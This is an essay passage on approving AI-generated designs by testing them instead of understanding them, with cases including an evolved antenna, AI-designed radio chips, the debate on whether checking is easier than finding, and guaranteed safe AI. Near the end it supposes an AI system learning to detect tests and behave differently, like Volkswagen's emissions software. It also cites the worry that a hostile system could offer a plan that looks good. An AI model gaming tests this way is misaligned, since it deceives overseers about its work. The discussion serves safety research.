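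The team restricted the new search to antennas with a single arm, and excluded branches because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely enough. Within a month they had a new antenna, which looks like a badly bent paperclip. Measurements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair a contractor had designed by conventional methods.

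Engineers understood this antenna much better than the tone circuit. Its shape is fully known, and they can use well-tested equations to calculate how a wire of that shape radiates. Nobody can give a reason for each bend, but the reviewers did not need one because they could measure whether the antenna met its numerical requirements. Before the search, engineers restricted the computer to a simpler kind of antenna, which met the harder requirements. Straightening a bend afterwards would have produced a new antenna, with no guarantee that it worked.

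### Chips that look like QR codes

In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues at Princeton published a method for using AI to design parts of wireless chips. At the very high frequencies these chips use, the shape of the metal largely determines what a circuit does. The designer can treat a layout as a grid of squares, each with or without metal. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows 2^256 layouts, about 10^77, and accurately simulating a single one is slow. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict a layout's electrical behaviour, and a search program used the predictions to look for layouts with the desired behaviour.

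The layouts of the AI-designed radio chips have no recognisable parts. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta said in a Princeton announcement reprinted by Wireless Design Online (2025). Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises his 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that one amplifier looked to him like an arbitrary pattern or a QR code, and that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

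The group had built and measured such circuits before, including an amplifier in *Deep Learning Based Inverse Designed Millimeter Wave Passives* (2023) that carried several gigabits of data per second. Measurement matters more here than it did for the antenna, because the neural network only approximates the physics. A search through huge numbers of layouts tends to pick ones whose performance the network overestimates. A slower, more accurate simulation can catch many of these errors, and measuring a prototype can catch errors in the simulation.

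It is harder to predict whether a simplified layout would work. Redrawing the metal with smooth, symmetrical edges would change the currents, so the new version would need its own simulation and prototype. An engineer could instead change one square at a time in simulation, much as Thompson did with cells, and might find that many squares don't matter. Florida State University's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that microwave devices designed by a similar method still perform well despite small manufacturing variations. That is encouraging, but a deliberate simplification would usually be a much bigger change.

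The layouts are likely to get harder to read. The Princeton work used a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026). The article describes a newer method from the University of Southern California that searches for layouts across several layers without a neural network. An engineer can still measure the finished chip on a test bench in the same way.

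### Whether checking is easier than finding

In all three cases, people accepted a design they could not have found themselves because they could test it. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, wrote in 2022 that verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, made the same case later that year. He argued that people can tell who won a match without being able to play, and can compare two phones without being able to build either. Even academic papers, which are hard to judge, take much less time to review than to write. Leike's plan for AI safety relied on this difference, because he wanted AI systems to do research that people would then evaluate.

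John Wentworth, an independent researcher, replied that the best-known support for this view is circular. People often cite NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are easy to check and seem hard to find. But computer scientists define NP by how easy the solutions are to check. Some other problems have solutions that are easier to find than to check. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

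Wentworth also gave the everyday example of a portable air conditioner with one hose. It takes in air from the room, uses it to carry away heat, and blows it outside. Warm air then seeps in through gaps in the building to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. A model with two hoses avoids this, but many buyers are delighted with one hose because they feel cold air coming out and don't notice the warm air coming in elsewhere. Christiano thought the loss was smaller than Wentworth claimed and that one hose could be a reasonable compromise.

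A slightly warm room does the buyer little harm, so the example shows only that flaws can escape notice. The coolants in older air conditioners and fridges are a more serious case. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 because they didn't burn or poison people, and they passed every test anyone thought to run. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

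Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most pessimistic argument, also in 2022. He argued that people could not tell by inspecting a superintelligent system's plan whether its consequences would be good, because the plan would act through a world they only partly understand. He compared them to medieval people shown the design of an air conditioner, who could not work out why it blows cold air because it relies on physics they don't know. Thompson faced a milder version of this problem. He had the complete wiring diagram of the tone circuit, but a simulation based on it failed to do what the chip did.

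This is a strong argument against approving a design just by reading it. It is weaker against testing, because the medieval readers could build the machine and hold a hand in front of it. Yudkowsky answers that for the plans that matter most, people would get only one try, and a hostile system could choose a plan that looks good until it is too late. Christiano thinks AI systems could help through many smaller contributions, which people could evaluate like other research, and he doesn't expect people to have to approve one decisive plan.

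The claim that people can safely use designs they could not have produced, as long as they check them, needs four premises:

1. Some test separates good designs from bad ones at a price the reviewer can afford.
2. The test covers the flaws that matter, including ones nobody has thought of.
3. Those flaws show up during the test and not years later.
4. If a bad design gets through anyway, people can repair the damage.

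Christiano and Leike mostly give reasons for the first. Wentworth attacks the second, and Yudkowsky denies the last three for a superintelligent system's most important plans. How far each is right depends on the kind of design:

| Design | Are tests cheap? | Do failures show? | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone circuit | Yes, five seconds each | Yes, on an oscilloscope | Yes, by reloading the chip |
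| The wireless chips | Yes in simulation, but prototypes cost far more | Yes, on a test bench | Yes, before mass production |
| The satellite antenna | Fairly cheap, in a test chamber | Yes, for the listed requirements | Not after launch |
| CFC coolants | Only for fire and poisoning | Not for decades | Only over decades |
| A microbe engineered to spread in the wild | Only in the laboratory | Perhaps only after release | Probably not |

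A reviewer needs very little explanation for the designs in the first two rows. The antenna's designers could not correct a mistake after launch, but before launch they could measure nearly everything that mattered. For the microbe, a reviewer would need to understand why it is safe, and she could learn little about that from the available tests.

A test that works well on people's designs can also fail on a machine's. Suppose a test passes every working design but also passes 1 in 1,000 of the faulty ones. If engineers submit 1,000 designs and half of them work, all 500 good designs pass, and there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one faulty design passes too. Now suppose a program generates a million designs, of which only ten work. The ten pass, but so do about 1,000 faulty ones, so a design that passes has only about a 1 per cent chance of working. A program that learns from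 the test results could do even worse, by moving towards faulty designs that the test passes, as the search for the tone circuit did at first.

A second test that the search has never used is a good defence against designs that exploit errors in the first. The antenna search optimised its designs in a simulator, so a design that exploited the simulator's errors would probably have failed in the test chamber.

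### Guaranteed safe AI

Hoping to give designs something closer to a proof, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system or design affects its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the design meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as less than one failure in a million uses.

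The specification for the clinic's vaccine fridge requires the battery to power it throughout any ten-hour cut, which takes 20 kilowatt-hours. In the world model, the cable loses 2 per cent and the battery delivers at least 70 per cent of its charge in freezing weather. The verifier rejects a 24-kilowatt-hour battery, which could deliver as little as 16.5, and accepts a 30-kilowatt-hour one, which would deliver at least 20.6. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the proof, so she can spend her time checking the world model and the specification.

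Suppose the temperature then falls to −30 degrees and the battery delivers only half its charge. The fridge stops after a little over seven hours. The proof is still correct, but it relied on a world model that was wrong.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this problem limits the whole approach, because proofs are about symbols and nobody can describe the physical world in enough detail to prove strong claims about it, particularly where living things are involved. Even computers can behave differently from the models that engineers use. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change data in neighbouring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. As in the tone circuit, the parts affected one another without being connected in the diagram. An ordinary proof about a program assumes that reading memory changes nothing,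 so it would not reveal this fault.

Supporters reply that the model can be incomplete as long as its predictions are cautious. It only has to give a range that the temperature in the shed will stay within, not the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safe fallback if the world stops matching the model. The clinic could fit a thermometer with an alarm, so that staff know to move the vaccines when the shed gets colder than the model's range.

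Experience with software suggests that a guarantee based on an imperfect model is still worth having. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, by feeding them random programs, and reported more than 300 previously unknown bugs. The errors they found in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof for most of its stages, were outside the proved parts. One arose because CompCert's model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Another program in the compilation process caught the resulting errors.

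The reply is convincing for compilers and fridges, because engineers know most of what can affect them and can often measure it. It is much less convincing for a new drug or a microbe, because nobody can state a reliable range for everything a human body or an ecosystem might do. A cautious model would have to allow for so many possibilities that it would rule out nearly every design, including good ones.

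Most of the progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on proofs. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language built for this purpose, and 27 per cent in Lean. By late 2026, AI systems had produced the verified version of zlib and millions of lines of checked mathematics, so a shortage of proofs is becoming less of an obstacle.

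World models have advanced less. In 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would weigh many theories of how the world works and estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and people could block actions that were too risky. This accounts for uncertainty better than a single model does, but it helps only if at least one of the theories includes the danger, and no theory of CFCs from 1930 would have included damage to the ozone layer.

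### Testing in stages and leaving a margin

Engineers have always had to approve designs without a complete model of the world, and they usually do it in stages. They might test a new chip in simulation, then as a prototype, then in a few thousand phones, and only then in millions. Each stage exposes the design to a wider range of conditions while limiting the damage if it fails. Testing can substitute for an explanation when the conditions of use resemble those of the tests. For the tone circuit, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that worked in all those conditions.

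Testing is much less useful for ruling out rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a device fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. That is 342 years for one device, or about four months for a thousand tested at once. But a four-month test can't reveal a part that wears out after a year.

A design can also pass its tests by detecting them and behaving differently while they run. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. People wrote that software on purpose, but an AI system rewarded for passing the laboratory test could produce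 a similar design without being asked to. Such a design is less likely to pass if it can't distinguish the test conditions from real use, but people can't always arrange such conditions when a failure would be dangerous.

A safety margin deals with a different kind of uncertainty. If engineers know that heavy lorries will cross a bridge but not how heavy the heaviest will be, they can build it to carry twice the weight they expect. The tone circuit, which had to separate tones of about 1 and 10 kilohertz, also had a margin. It gave the right steady output for any tone below 1.6 kilohertz or above 4.5 kilohertz. Moderate changes in temperature shifted these limits without causing errors.

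Safety margins do little against a kind of failure the designers never considered. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could bear the steady pressure of very strong winds. In November 1940, four months after it opened, it collapsed in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour, because its twisting changed the airflow in a way that made it twist further. Making it stronger against steady pressure would not have addressed this. Once engineers understood what had happened, they began testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels before construction.
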